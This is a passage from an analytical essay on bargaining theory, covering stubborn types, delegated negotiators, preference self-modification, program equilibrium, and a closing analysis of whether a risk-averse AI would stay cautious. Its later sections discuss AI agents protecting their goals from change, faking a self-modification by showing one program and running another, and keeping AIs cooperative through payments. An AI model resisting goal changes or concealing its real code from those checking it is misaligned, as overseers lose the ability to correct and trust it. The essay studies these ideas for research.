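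In some of these equilibria, the stubborn players make the more modest demands. Suppose that half of all players are stubborn and ask for one third, while rational players ask for four fifths. Two stubborn players split the money equally, and a rational player who meets a stubborn one gives in at once and takes the remaining two thirds. Two rational players fight a waiting contest worth one fifth to each. On average a rational player gets about 0.43 and a stubborn one about 0.42. Stubborn players have good reason to be moderate, because two of them with incompatible demands would never agree. Players who make extravagant demands here therefore reveal that they can back down, whereas a madman strategy needs such demands to suggest that they can't.

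This range of outcomes depends on how players interpret an unexpected demand. Many of Sanktjohanser's equilibria exist because players assume that such a demand comes from a rational player who will eventually yield. If they always had to allow some chance that the demand came from a stubborn player, the only symmetric equilibrium in which both types make the same demands would be an equal split.

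Reputation matters less if the parties have good alternatives to a deal with each other. Compte and Jehiel showed that sufficiently attractive outside options determine the outcome rather than any reputation for stubbornness, according to an earlier version of *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser 2022).

### The assurance problem

In all these models, conceding ends the danger. Stubborn players stop once they get the share they demanded, and so does Acharya and Grillo's crazy attacker. Acharya and Grillo acknowledge that this rules out crazy types who demand more each time someone appeases them. In a real dispute, a threat gives Ben a reason to yield only if he will be safer afterwards, so Ana has to persuade him both that she will attack if he refuses and that she won't if he agrees.

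Suppose that a reckless opponent in the small game attacks half the time even after Ben concedes. Ben now loses 1 + 2.5q on average by conceding and still loses 5q by resisting, so his threshold for conceding rises from 1/5 to 2/5. If one person in ten is reckless, sane people can bluff only one time in six, and bluffing becomes profitable only when more than two people in five are reckless. If reckless opponents attacked after a concession more than four times in five, Ben would resist even someone he knew to be reckless.

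A sane bluffer would keep her side of the bargain, but she can't prove it without revealing that she is sane. Her promise to stop becomes less credible the more convincingly she claims to have no control over herself. Acharya and Grillo cite the political scientist Alex Weisiger, who argued that uncertainty about leaders' intentions can lead people to believe that some leaders are by disposition unable to commit to peace.

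The severity of the problem depends on the kind of recklessness Ana imitates. A calculating risk-lover will honour a deal that is better for her than fighting, so Ben can safely concede. Someone with extreme aims may respond to the first concession by demanding more, and someone who acts out of rage may attack whatever Ben does. Ana therefore has reason to appear reckless about one demand and dependable about everything else. She could also let Ben concede in stages, each conditional on her restraint so far, or give up some of her means of attack once he has yielded. Such arrangements reassure Ben, but they also show him that she can plan and control herself, which may make him doubt her threat.

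## Theory: sending a more reckless representative

A sane negotiator who bluffs has to convince the other side that she is reckless. Ana avoids this problem if she has Carl negotiate for her, since he has his own reasons to hold out. Even if Ben understands Ana perfectly, he still has to deal with Carl.

### Why a representative can hold out

Schelling used the example of a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer. If the seller knows this, the buyer can't convincingly claim that $16,000 is his limit. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he can truthfully say that he won't go above $16,000.

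A representative can give a bargainer the same firmness in two ways. He may carry instructions that he cannot change. For example, a board of directors may authorize him to pay at most $16,000 and not meet again for months. Or he may have incentives of his own. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the motorist it insures, because it needs people in later accidents to believe its threats.

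In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) extended the idea to extortionists who employ thugs and sadists, and to governments that give authority to a commander whose motives are well known. Carrying out a failed threat usually brings the principal nothing, but these delegates would do it anyway. A firm that uses a collection agency benefits more simply, because its debtors can no longer plead with it directly.

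One of his numerical examples, retold with Ana and Ben, has Ben move first:

| Ben's move | Reply from Ana's side | Ana gets | Ben gets | Delegate gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | Hold out | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Concede | Give in | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Stand firm | Hold out | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Stand firm | Give in | 1 | 5 | 0 |

If Ana replies for herself, she gives in whenever Ben stands firm, because 1 is better than 0. Ben therefore stands firm and gets 5. But the delegate always gets 1 more by holding out. Against him, Ben gets 3 if he concedes and 2 if he doesn't, so he concedes. Ana gets 5, and even if she pays the delegate's 2 herself, she keeps 3 instead of the 1 she would get alone. As before, this works only if Ben knows that she cannot overrule her delegate.

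### Choosing a bolder person

Ana can get a tougher representative most directly by choosing someone less afraid of breakdown. A risk-neutral Carl wins $50 from a risk-neutral Ben by the formula a/(a + b), as much as Ana would get if Ben believed her claim to be risk-neutral. Sending a risk-lover can backfire if the parties may agree on a lottery, just as claiming to be one can. A bold temperament is also hard to demonstrate, and it may be easier to show Ben a contract.

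### Writing the contract

Suppose Carl is risk-neutral and earns 5 percent of whatever he wins for Ana, plus a bonus of $2 if the talks fail. He then prefers failure to any deal that brings her less than $40, because 5 percent of $40 is $2.

To find the deal he reaches, treat the $100 as one unit. Let x be the amount he wins, s his share of it and B his bonus for failure. The Nash solution maximises

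(sx − B) × (1 − x).

The slope of this product is s(1 − x) − (sx − B), which is zero at

x = (1 + B/s)/2.

With s = 0.05 and B = 0.02, Carl wins 0.70, and Ana keeps 95 percent of that, or 0.665. If Ana had bargained in person, with her square-root utility, she would have got only a third. A risk-neutral principal bargaining in person would have got 0.50.

The bonus raises Carl's disagreement point without changing the curvature of his utility function. He is still risk-neutral, but he bargains like someone who would get $40 elsewhere if the talks failed. A contract that paid him in proportion to the square of his winnings would change the curvature instead. He would then bargain like a person with u(w) = w² and win two thirds of the money, as long as only sure splits were possible.

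Kirstein (2009), in *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining*, derived the formula for the bonus contract and asked which version is best for the principal. Carl must earn at least what he could earn elsewhere, and the bonus must not be so large that he prefers failure to every possible deal. Suppose he could earn $3.50 elsewhere. By Kirstein's formula, each of these contracts pays him exactly that:

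| Carl's commission | Bonus if talks fail | Least he will accept for Ana | What he wins | What Ana keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $0 | $0 | $50.00 | $46.50 |
| 5% | $2.00 | $40 | $70.00 | $66.50 |
| 4% | $3.00 | $75 | $87.50 | $84.00 |
| 3.5% | $3.50 | $100 | $100.00 | $96.50 |

The toughest contract costs Ana no more than the mildest, because with full information the talks never fail and she never pays the bonus. Kirstein therefore recommends the last row, where the commission and the bonus both equal Carl's outside earnings and Ben gets nothing. Ana gains from delegating only if those earnings are less than half of what the two sides would gain from a deal. Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, again finds that the best contract combines a small share with a high reward for failure, and adds that the delegate's bargaining skill does not affect it.

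Economists usually give the opposite advice for a risk-neutral agent, which is to "sell the shop" to him. He pays a fixed fee and keeps everything he earns, so he has every reason to work hard. Kirstein's model doesn't include effort, and under the contract in the last row Carl has no financial reason to make an effort.

The last contract is also fragile, because it leaves both Carl and Ben no better off with a deal than without one. Suppose Ben turns out to have an offer of $20 from someone else, so Carl can win at most $80. They still reach a deal under the 4 percent contract, but under the 3.5 percent contract the talks fail, and Ana pays $3.50 and gets nothing.

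Kirstein suggests that his result may explain why estate agents in the United States earn commissions of only about 6 percent. An agent who pushes the price of a house from $420,000 to $430,000 earns just $600 more, which is little reason to risk losing the sale. Kirstein's formula gives this explanation limited support. A small commission saves the seller money, but it makes the agent tougher only if the agent also gains something from a failed sale. Otherwise the commission cancels out, and the predicted price is the same whether the commission is 6 percent or 60.

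Delegates with little at stake are also cheap to bribe. Under the 5 percent contract, Carl earns $3.50 for a deal that gives Ana $70 and Ben $30. If Ben secretly paid him $3 to accept $30 for Ana, Carl would earn $4.50 including the bribe, and Ben would be $37 better off. Schelling saw a similar weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel it. He thought such commitments would hold better if the third party was hard to reach or was an institution that depended on its reputation for never renegotiating.

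### When both sides send someone

Suppose Ben also sends a delegate, Dora, on the same terms as Carl, 5 percent and a $2 bonus. Each delegate insists on at least $40, and they agree on $50 each. If both will work for the $2.50 this earns them, each principal keeps $47.50. Two risk-neutral principals would have kept $50 each by meeting in person, but a principal who comes in person and faces the other's delegate gets only $30.

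Tougher contracts make things worse. If each delegate earns 4 percent of the share they win, or a $3 bonus if the talks fail, each insists on at least $75 of the $100. The talks then fail, and each principal owes $3.

*Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (Segendorff, 1998) summarises a more general result that Stephen Jones proved in 1989. When both principals send agents to divide two private goods, they cannot both do better than if both had bargained in person.

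In Segendorff's model, each of two nations divides its resources between something that benefits only itself, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as lower emissions. Without an agreement, they produce too little of the public good because neither takes the other's benefit into account. In each nation a principal, who might be the decisive voter, picks a citizen to negotiate.

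The outcome depends on who decides what a nation does if talks fail. If the principals decide, delegation never leaves them worse off than no negotiations, although at least one does worse than if both had negotiated in person. If the agents decide, each principal has a reason to appoint someone who cares less about emissions than she does. Such an agent would do little to cut emissions after a breakdown, which makes a breakdown worse for the other nation and weakens its bargaining position. But when both principals do this, the agreement produces less of the public good. Both do worse than when the agents have less authority, and they may do worse than if nobody had negotiated at all.

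Segendorff's tough agents are strong because they want the public good less, not because they love risk. In the game where agents have full authority, their utility functions are more concave than those of the principals who appoint them, which would normally mean they are more risk averse.

Elections can have the same effect. *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* (Lamprecht and Thum, 2022) cites work by Buchholz, Haupt and Peters on countries whose pollution spills over completely to each other. Voters there elect governments that place no value on the environment, so those governments have nothing to gain from bargaining. The median voter could be better off if the countries did not negotiate.

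### Contracts the other side cannot see

So far, Ben has known the terms of Carl's contract. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a secret contract can also commit an agent. He found that it can't, in the sense that it makes no new Nash equilibria possible, if two conditions hold and everyone knows that they do. The first is that some contract solves the usual problems between principal and agent, such as motivating the agent. The second is that the two have the same preferences over income and effort.

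The reason is easiest to see when both sides write down their demands at the same time. Ben's demand cannot depend on a clause he hasn't seen. So whatever he demands, Ana does best if Carl replies as she would have herself, and Ben can work this out.

Katz thought that these conditions would usually fail in practice. He showed that when they fail, terms that a principal writes only to motivate an agent or share risk with him can also commit the agent in his dealings with others. For example, if Ben knows that lawyers usually work for a percentage, he can guess something about Carl's incentives without reading the contract.

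Secrecy also matters less when one side moves first. Suppose Ben can offer Ana's side either $60 or $10, and Carl must accept or refuse. If Ben believes that Carl's contract would make him refuse $10, he offers $60. Carl accepts, so the clause is never used and Ana has no reason to remove it, which makes Ben's belief correct. But Ben could just as well expect Carl to accept $10. Ben would then offer $10, and Ana would want Carl to accept it.

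*Unobservable contracts as precommitments* studies games played in stages, in which both players can hire agents. It shows that secret contracts can sustain any Nash equilibrium of the game without agents that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, even if it rests on a threat the players would not carry out themselves. Delegation can therefore help both sides reach an outcome that each prefers. It can also sustain an outcome that suits only one of them, and the result depends largely on which contract each side expects the other to have written.

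According to *Unobserved Delegation*, the benefit of an unseen delegate depends on whether the principal gives him instructions or incentives, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. Delegation may be easier to make visible when the delegate is software, since computer systems could become much better at showing others how they work internally, as *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* points out.

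### A delegate nobody knows

Ana may even benefit if Ben cannot tell what her delegate wants. *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining* (Konrad and Thum, 2020) studies delegates whose preferences match their principal's on average but may differ in either direction.

Suppose Ben is selling a painting worth $100 to Ana and nothing to him, and he names one price she can take or leave. If he knows what it is worth to her, he charges $100 and she gains nothing. Suppose she instead sends a stranger who is equally likely to pay up to $70 or up to $130. Ben can charge $70 and be sure of a sale, or charge $130 and sell half the time, which brings him $65 on average. So he charges $70, and Ana saves $30.

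Too much uncertainty would hurt Ana. If the stranger's limit were either $60 or $140, Ben would charge $140, since an even chance of $140 is better for him than a sure $60. Half the time, Ana would then pay $140 for a painting worth $100 to her. In this example, the best spread for her is about $33 above or below $100.

In the bluffing game, Ben's doubt came from the small number of truly reckless people he might meet. Here Ana creates the doubt herself, without needing a reputation for toughness. Lamprecht and Thum suggest that a negotiator without a track record may be useful for this reason. A delegate known to be tough would be better still, because if Ben knew that the delegate would pay no more than $20, he would charge $20. Keeping Ben uncertain is most useful when Ana can't find such a delegate or can't prove that she has.

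Konrad and Thum let the seller send an opaque delegate too, and found many equilibria. In a large set of them, the uncertainty never prevents a sale, and the buyer does better than without delegation. Lamprecht and Thum note that in other equilibria the talks may fail. When they applied the idea to a public good, the two sides always agreed but provided too little of it.

### Keeping the option to step in

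*Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2020) models a principal who chooses in each round of talks whether to send a delegate or negotiate herself, and who cannot commit to her later choices. The other side makes all the offers. Only the delegate knows how costly an agreement would be to carry out, as a military expert might know more about an arms treaty than a president does.

If the principal could promise to use the delegate in every round, the other side would immediately offer enough to satisfy him even if the costs were very high. Without that promise, this result does not hold. Each refusal suggests that the costs are higher, and after enough refusals the principal would rather negotiate herself. Expecting this, the other side makes lower offers to the delegate, which gives the principal even less reason to keep using him.

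The principal therefore gains from a delegate only at the start of the talks. The other side does better when the delegate's interests are closer to the principal's, which fits Schelling's point that a useful representative has different incentives from the person who sends him.

Kosterina sees this pattern in the talks over Iran's nuclear programme. Negotiators whose preferences were close to the Supreme Leader's made little progress. In 2013 the less extreme Hassan Rouhani became president and appointed Javad Zarif as foreign minister, and the two sides signed a deal in 2015. One case is weak evidence for the model, particularly because the government changed along with the negotiator. If Kosterina's reading is right, the delegate who made the difference was more eager to agree than his predecessors and therefore hardly reckless.

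### Leaders with a bias towards war

Countries also bargain through their leaders. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) asks when citizens would want a leader more warlike than themselves. It defines political bias as a leader's share of the gains from war divided by his share of the costs. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country does. A general who expects power or glory from victory has a higher bias, while a president who would lose office after a defeat may have a lower one. In this model, as with Carl's bonus, a leader can be aggressive without liking risk.

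In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country therefore has an expected gain of 20 and an expected loss of 30, including the cost of the war. An unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. A leader with a bias of 3 counts the gain of 20 as 60, so he values war at 30 more than peace. He also counts payments at three times their size, so a payment of 10 is just enough to keep him from going to war.

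| Biases of the two leaders | What happens | Result for country 1 | Result for country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Peace without payment | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | Country 2 pays for peace | +10 | −10 |
| 1 and 3 | Country 1 pays for peace | −10 | +10 |
| 3 and 3 | War | −10 on average | −10 on average |

A country gains from a biased leader if its neighbour has an unbiased one. If both have leaders with a bias of 3, no payment can prevent war. Jackson and Morelli conclude that an equilibrium without war always exists and that at least one country chooses a biased leader in it. They also find equilibria in which both countries choose extremely biased leaders and go to war because each expects the other to do so, but they consider these less reasonable.

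The bias helps citizens only if countries can make payments or other concessions to avoid war. Otherwise the leader decides only whether to fight, and citizens do best with someone who would decide as they would. The bias must also be small enough that the other country is willing to make such concessions. In the example, any bias above 3 leads to war.

The country that receives a payment must also be able to commit to peace, because the payment makes it richer and may make it more likely to win a war. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 10 raises the aggressor's chance of winning from one half to three quarters, and it attacks anyway. A payment of 8 barely changes that chance, and the aggressor does not attack.

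War can occur even with enforceable agreements if a country has to choose its leader before it knows what a war would be worth. Suppose that the winner will take either 40 or 60 from the loser, and that country 1 picks its leader before it knows which. Country 2 can always buy off a leader with a bias of 2, by paying 5 if the winner would take 40 and 10 if it would take 60. A leader with a bias of 3 gets 10 if the amount is 40 but goes to war if it is 60, and country 1 loses an average of 10 in that war.

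If the chance of the lower prize is 90 percent, the leader with a bias of 3 brings country 1 an average of 8, while the leader with a bias of 2 brings it 5.5. The country therefore chooses the more warlike leader and goes to war one time in ten. By the same calculation, it would accept up to a 20 percent risk of war to get larger payments.

*Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. A country that can select its leader still always picks one biased towards war, and war sometimes breaks out only after a long delay.

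## Theory: agents that rewrite their own preferences

A delegate is useful only as long as nobody overrules or bribes him. If Ana changes her own preferences instead, she needs no delegate. People can do this only slowly and imperfectly, but a computer program might do it by editing a few lines of its own code.

Theorists model a change of preferences as part of a two-stage game. In the first stage, each agent chooses its new preferences, and the other sees the choice. In the second stage, they bargain, each acting on its new preferences. The theorist then scores the result by each agent's original preferences.

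### Two agents and $100

Suppose Ana and Ben are both risk-neutral and can divide $100 only in sure amounts. Each can keep the utility function u(w) = w or adopt u(w) = w². The Nash solution then gives Ana these amounts:

| | Ben keeps his preferences | Ben modifies |
|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps her preferences | $50 | $33.33 |
| Ana modifies | $66.67 | $50 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana gets $16.67 more by modifying, and the same is true for him. Modifying is therefore a dominant strategy, but if both do it, they get $50 each, the same as if neither had. Acquiring a taste for risk helps only if the other side can't do so too. As with misreported risk attitudes, the gain also disappears if the two can agree on a lottery.

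Now suppose, for illustration, that two modified agents fail to agree 60 percent of the time because each holds out for the larger share. Each then expects 40 percent of $50, or $20. If Ben has modified, Ana does better to keep her preferences and take $33.33.

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In two of its equilibria, one agent modifies and the other doesn't. There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each modifies with a probability p that leaves the other indifferent:

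66.67(1 − p) + 20p = 50(1 − p) + 33.33p, so p ≈ 0.56.

Each agent then expects about $41. Both modify in 31 percent of encounters, and the talks fail in about 19 percent.

If two modified agents failed to agree less than a third of the time, modifying would still be dominant. With a failure rate just under one third, both would always modify, and each would expect just over $33. Above one third, agents modify less often as the failure rate rises, and both do better on average. If two modified agents never agreed, each would modify only one time in three and expect about $44.

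The failure rate can also follow from how the agents behave once they have modified. If they play the toughness game from Rasmusen's first example, they average these amounts out of $100:

| | Ana's average | Ben's average | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither modifies | $25.00 | $25.00 | 50% |
| Only Ana modifies | $24.26 | $17.16 | 41% |
| Both modify | $16.67 | $16.67 | 33% |

If only Ana modifies her preferences, she gets about 59 percent of the money when they agree, but she loses slightly more from the extra breakdowns than she gains from the larger share. Keeping one's original preferences is now the dominant strategy, the reverse of the first game. Whether a bargainer gains by acquiring a taste for risk therefore depends on how much the opponent concedes and how often the talks fail as a result.

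### Preferences that evolve

Most formal work on this question is about evolution rather than deliberate choice. In these models, people act on the preferences they have, and those who obtain more resources have more descendants or imitators. Resources therefore determine whether a change in preferences succeeds, as an agent's original preferences do when the agent chooses the change deliberately.

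Güth and Yaari introduced this approach in 1992, in *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games*. They showed that a willingness to punish greedy partners, even at a loss to oneself, can spread if potential partners know about it and behave better as a result.

*The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) applied the idea to negotiation. It started from experiments in which people demand more for things they already own and judge disputes in their own favour, which suggests that people become tougher when they face an opponent. Heifetz and Segev argue that an opponent who can see this toughness adjusts his behaviour in ways that can leave the tough person with more. Under a certain class of bargaining rules, the population ends up moderately tough.

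*A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) adds evolving preferences to a standard model of international conflict. In this model, "irrationally" tough actors get better bargains but also fight more wasteful conflicts, which is a reason for moderation. The game of Chicken has a similar tradeoff.

In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved more generally that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of the distortion benefits that player. A small distortion does the player almost no direct harm, because actions close to the best one do nearly as well. But it also changes what the opponent does, and that effect is usually larger.

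One of their examples can be read as two firms choosing how much to produce. Each firm earns (100 − ½y − x)x, where x is its own output and y is its rival's. If both firms see demand correctly, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. If one overestimates demand by about 5.4, it produces almost 43, its rival cuts back to about 39, and the overconfident firm earns 1,607. Under natural selection, both firms end up overestimating demand by about 5.3 and each earns about 1,551, so, as in the first bargaining game, a change that helps one side doesn't help both.

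Under the theorem, the beneficial distortion may be towards toughness, generosity or timidity, depending on the game. The theorem assumes that players can see each other's preferences, can adjust their actions by small amounts and are not already at the limit of what they can do. It holds for "almost every game", and Rasmusen's example is an exception. When both sides start out identical, Ben's best level of toughness doesn't respond to a small change in Ana's, so she gains nothing to offset her loss from the distortion.

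### When the other side cannot see the change

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) compares what happens when individuals can and cannot see each other's preferences. If they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with its real payoffs. A hidden taste for risk gives Ben no reason to concede, so it only harms Ana.

If preferences are visible and every possible preference can arise, as Dekel and his colleagues assume, a stable outcome must be efficient. A population that wastes money on failed talks cannot last, because newcomers can appear who do better by recognising one another and cooperating among themselves while treating everyone else as before. The overconfident firms' biases can persist, even though they cost both firms money, because the firms can vary only in how far they misjudge demand.

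The results are more delicate when players see each other's preferences only occasionally or imperfectly. Dekel and his colleagues found that even a rare chance of seeing an opponent's preferences perfectly can upset equilibria that would be stable if preferences were hidden. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that this depends on how much players' signals reveal about each other's preferences. If the signals reveal almost nothing, every strict equilibrium (one in which any player who deviated would do worse) remains stable however often players receive them. Heifetz and colleagues found that distortions survived in the two-firm example when each firm observed the other's bias with limited error.

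Whether toughness survives also depends on the rules of the negotiation. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) found that toughness survives in a two-stage game in which both sides make demands, and that it can waste almost everything there is to divide. In an ultimatum game, where one side makes a single offer and the other accepts or refuses, selection eliminates toughness unless the proposer can directly observe that the responder is committed to refusing low offers.

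These results describe what survives over many encounters. A program that rewrites itself once, before a single important negotiation, has no such process to correct its mistakes, so it has to predict how its opponent will react.

### Why software would usually leave its goals alone

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most goal-directed systems would try to protect their goals from change. Suppose a program has the goal of preserving books and could rewrite itself to enjoy burning them. It would judge that change by its present goals, under which the burnt books are a loss and the later pleasure of burning them has no value.

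Omohundro allowed for three exceptions. A program's goals might refer to its own goals, as when it wants to have a particular utility function. Storing the goals might use up a large part of its resources. Or changing its goals might make its threats credible. For example, a program could give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show a potential attacker that it had done so. If the attacker believed it, he might leave the program alone, and the program would never have to act on the desire.

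This third exception is the self-modification Ana was considering. Omohundro noted that the opponent has to believe what the program reveals, and that this adds further complications.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) studies the simplest case, in which each player submits a program to act for them and the programs can read each other's code before choosing a move.

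In the game of Chicken above, Ana could submit a program that keeps her original preferences if Ben's program is identical to hers and otherwise modifies them. If Ben submits the same program, both keep their original preferences and each gets $50. If he submits anything else, Ana's preferences are modified and he can get at most $33.33. Neither has a reason to switch, so the even split is an equilibrium, unlike in the earlier version where each side chose whether to modify.

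Reading each other's code doesn't guarantee this result. If Ana submits a program that always modifies, Ben can do no better than to submit one that never does. They then split the money $66.67 to $33.33, and this is also an equilibrium. Tennenholtz showed more generally that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, which is $33.33 here.

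The program that requires an identical copy is also brittle. If Ben writes the same rule in slightly different words, the programs don't match, so both modify and each side expects only $20. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposed a more tolerant design. Its program usually simulates how the other would respond to it and copies that response, but with a small probability it cooperates without simulating, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

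A program that can commit itself this precisely may not need a taste for risk, because it could instead commit to refusing anything below $90. A taste for risk is more flexible. If Ben turns out to have a good offer elsewhere, an agent with a taste for risk will still accept less, while a fixed demand would end the talks. But a fixed demand is easier for Ben to check, and it doesn't affect decisions outside the negotiation.

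### Racing to commit first

In Chicken, Ana gains by modifying her preferences before Ben modifies his, provided he finds out in time. Ben has the same incentive, so both may hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) warned in *The Commitment Races Problem* that agents that hurry may commit before they understand the situation, and that their commitments may be incompatible.

Learning about the opponent can even be a disadvantage. If Ana works out that Ben is sure to modify his preferences, her best reply is to keep hers and take $33.33. So Ben would like her to work this out, and she might prefer to commit to modifying hers before she thinks about him. If both reason this way, both modify without learning about the other, and each expects $20.

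Kokotajlo identifies an incentive but does not establish how often such races would happen. They require commitments that are quick to make and hard to undo. Conditional commitments, like Ana's program, can remove some of the pressure, since she loses nothing by waiting to see whether Ben's program matches hers. But each side must still choose its condition, and the two might be incompatible, for example if Ana's program accepts only an even split and Ben's accepts only 60 percent for him.

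### Making threats harmless

An agent can also change its preferences to make conflict less harmful. *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (Baumann, 2017) proposes giving an agent an extra goal, so that threats target that goal instead of what the agent really cares about. Its example is a strong desire to prevent anyone from creating a platinum sphere of one particular size, which would otherwise matter to nobody.

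Suppose Ben threatens to destroy Ana's archive, which is worth $100 to her, unless she pays him $40. She pays half the time. The other half she refuses, and he carries out the threat. Her average loss is $70. Now suppose that, before any threat, she had changed her preferences so that she disliked the creation of the sphere as much as the loss of the archive. If Ben threatens to make the sphere instead and she responds exactly as before, he still gets $20 on average. But he never destroys anything she originally cared about, so by her original preferences her average loss falls from $70 to $20.

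The new goal is difficult to get right. If Ana refuses more often when Ben threatens to make the sphere, he will go back to threatening the archive. If she gives in more often, or if spheres are much cheaper to make than archives are to destroy, she will attract more threats than before. Ben also has to believe she really cares about the sphere.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed a related idea for delegates in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They looked for instructions that leave every principal at least as well off as before, however the delegates would otherwise have played. The principals can then agree to make a failure to settle the dispute less harmful without agreeing on who should win it. Unlike adopting a taste for risk, giving such instructions doesn't aim to get either side a larger share.

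### Backups, fakes and side effects

Ben will concede only if the change in Ana's preferences lasts, but a program can keep a copy of its old preferences and restore them. Deleting her own copy isn't enough, because her owner may have one too. Ana could set the old preferences to return automatically after the negotiation, which would limit the harm the new ones do. But if Ben knows when they will return and can delay until then, he will wait.

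Ana may also fake the change. She could show Ben one program and run another, or let the program he has read negotiate while a hidden one controls whether she signs. If Ana is a neural network, reading the code may not help Ben much, because her behaviour depends on a great many numbers and none is labelled as her attitude to risk. If faking is easy, Ben faces the bluffing game again, with genuinely modified agents in place of the reckless ones.

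If the change is genuine, it also affects Ana's decisions that have nothing to do with Ben. Suppose she has $54 and someone offers to sell her, for all of it, a ticket with a 30 percent chance of paying $100. Under her new utility function, the money is worth 54² = 2,916 and the ticket is worth 0.3 × 100² = 3,000, so she buys it. Under her original, risk-neutral preferences, the ticket is worth $30, so by that measure she has lost $24, more than the $16.67 she gained from Ben. Other sellers may notice and offer her similar bets.

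She could avoid this by limiting the new taste to her negotiation with Ben. It would then work much like the contract she might have written for Carl.

### Would a cautious AI stay cautious?

If caution is a disadvantage in bargaining, a cautious agent that can rewrite itself may want to remove it. This matters for *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the research organisation Forethought to train AI systems to be risk-averse so that modest payments can keep them cooperative. Forethought recommends CARA risk aversion, with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w) as its main example, where w is in dollars. Such an AI would prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of controlling the universe. Forethought concedes that this seems unwise but argues that the preference is reflectively stable, meaning that the AI would have no reason to abandon it after thinking it over.

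A money pump exploits an agent through a series of trades that each look good to it but together leave it worse off. A Dutch book exploits it through a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. An agent with CARA preferences maximises expected utility, which protects it from the usual money pumps. If its probabilities are coherent, it is also safe from the usual Dutch books.

Many cautious people would refuse a favourable bet once but accept a hundred such bets together, which can make their caution look inconsistent. A CARA agent that refuses each of several independent bets will also refuse them all together. It refuses a bet X whenever the average of e^(−0.01X) is above 1. For independent bets taken together, this average is the product of the separate averages, and a product of numbers above 1 is also above 1. For the same reason, many copies of the agent would not all prefer to take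 the bets as a group.

Neither of Forethought's two discussions of reflective stability covers bargaining. An agent can be immune to every money pump and still get poor terms because others know it fears a breakdown in negotiations. We can use the Nash bargaining solution to calculate how much it would give up to avoid this. The table below assumes that the opponent is risk-neutral, that neither side gets anything without a deal, and that deals can't involve lotteries. The last column gives the highest risk of breakdown the AI would accept, judged by its original preferences, to get the terms a risk-neutral bargainer would get.

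| Sum to divide | What the CARA agent gets | What it would get if risk-neutral | Highest risk of breakdown it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $44 | $50 | 9% |
| $400 | $131 | $200 | 16% |
| $1,000 | $218 | $500 | 11% |
| $1,000,000 | $921 | $500,000 | 0.01% |

When $1 million is at stake, a cautious agent loses almost half a million dollars but little utility, because $921 already brings it close to its maximum utility. The pressure to change its preferences is greatest when a few hundred dollars are at stake, and even then it is moderate.

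The agent also has good reason to fear what a risk-neutral version of itself would do outside bargaining. That version would turn down a sure $394 for an even chance of controlling the universe, a gamble the original agent values at about $69. This supports Forethought's conclusion, but only as it applies to a general change of preferences. The agent could still adopt a rule that applied only to bargaining, or send a risk-neutral delegate.

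Threats are a more serious problem because the AI's utility has no floor, so a large enough threatened loss can matter to it even if the threat is barely credible. By the utility function above, an AI with a few thousand dollars would pay up to about $177 to remove a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. Forethought does consider outsiders who offer the AI money, but its reasoning doesn't extend to threats. It argues that the AI would usually trust its developers more, and that outsiders couldn't make up for this by offering larger sums, because the AI's utility has a ceiling.

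Anyone who knew this could profit from threatening the AI, yet the AI might still choose not to become an agent that never gives in. Suppose that after this change there was still a one-in-a-million chance that someone would take the $2,000 to punish it for refusing to pay. The original AI would pay up to about $619 to avoid that risk, so it would rather keep paying the $177. Even after reflection, its caution would keep it easy to exploit. A surrogate goal might suit it better, since a threat carried out against the surrogate wouldn't harm anything it originally cared about.

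## Theory: menus of lotteries that reveal the true risk attitude

So far Ben has had to guess how much risk Ana will really bear. He could instead offer her several options and learn from the one she picks. Economists call this screening, and it works only if Ana has no reason to pick an option meant for someone with a different risk attitude.

### How a menu separates people

Suppose Ben knows that Ana is one of two types, either risk-neutral or cautious with square-root utility. He offers her a choice between $40 for sure and a ticket with an even chance of $100 or nothing. A risk-neutral Ana values the ticket at $50 and takes it. A cautious Ana values it at $25 and takes the money. Ben therefore learns her type from her choice.

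For a menu to work like this, each type must like its own item at least as much as walking away (the participation constraint) and at least as much as the items meant for other types (the incentive constraint). Ben's menu meets the participation constraint because both items are gifts, and the incentive constraint because $40 lies between the two types' certainty equivalents. If he offered $20, both types would take the ticket, and if he offered $60, both would take the money.

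### Insurance and auctions

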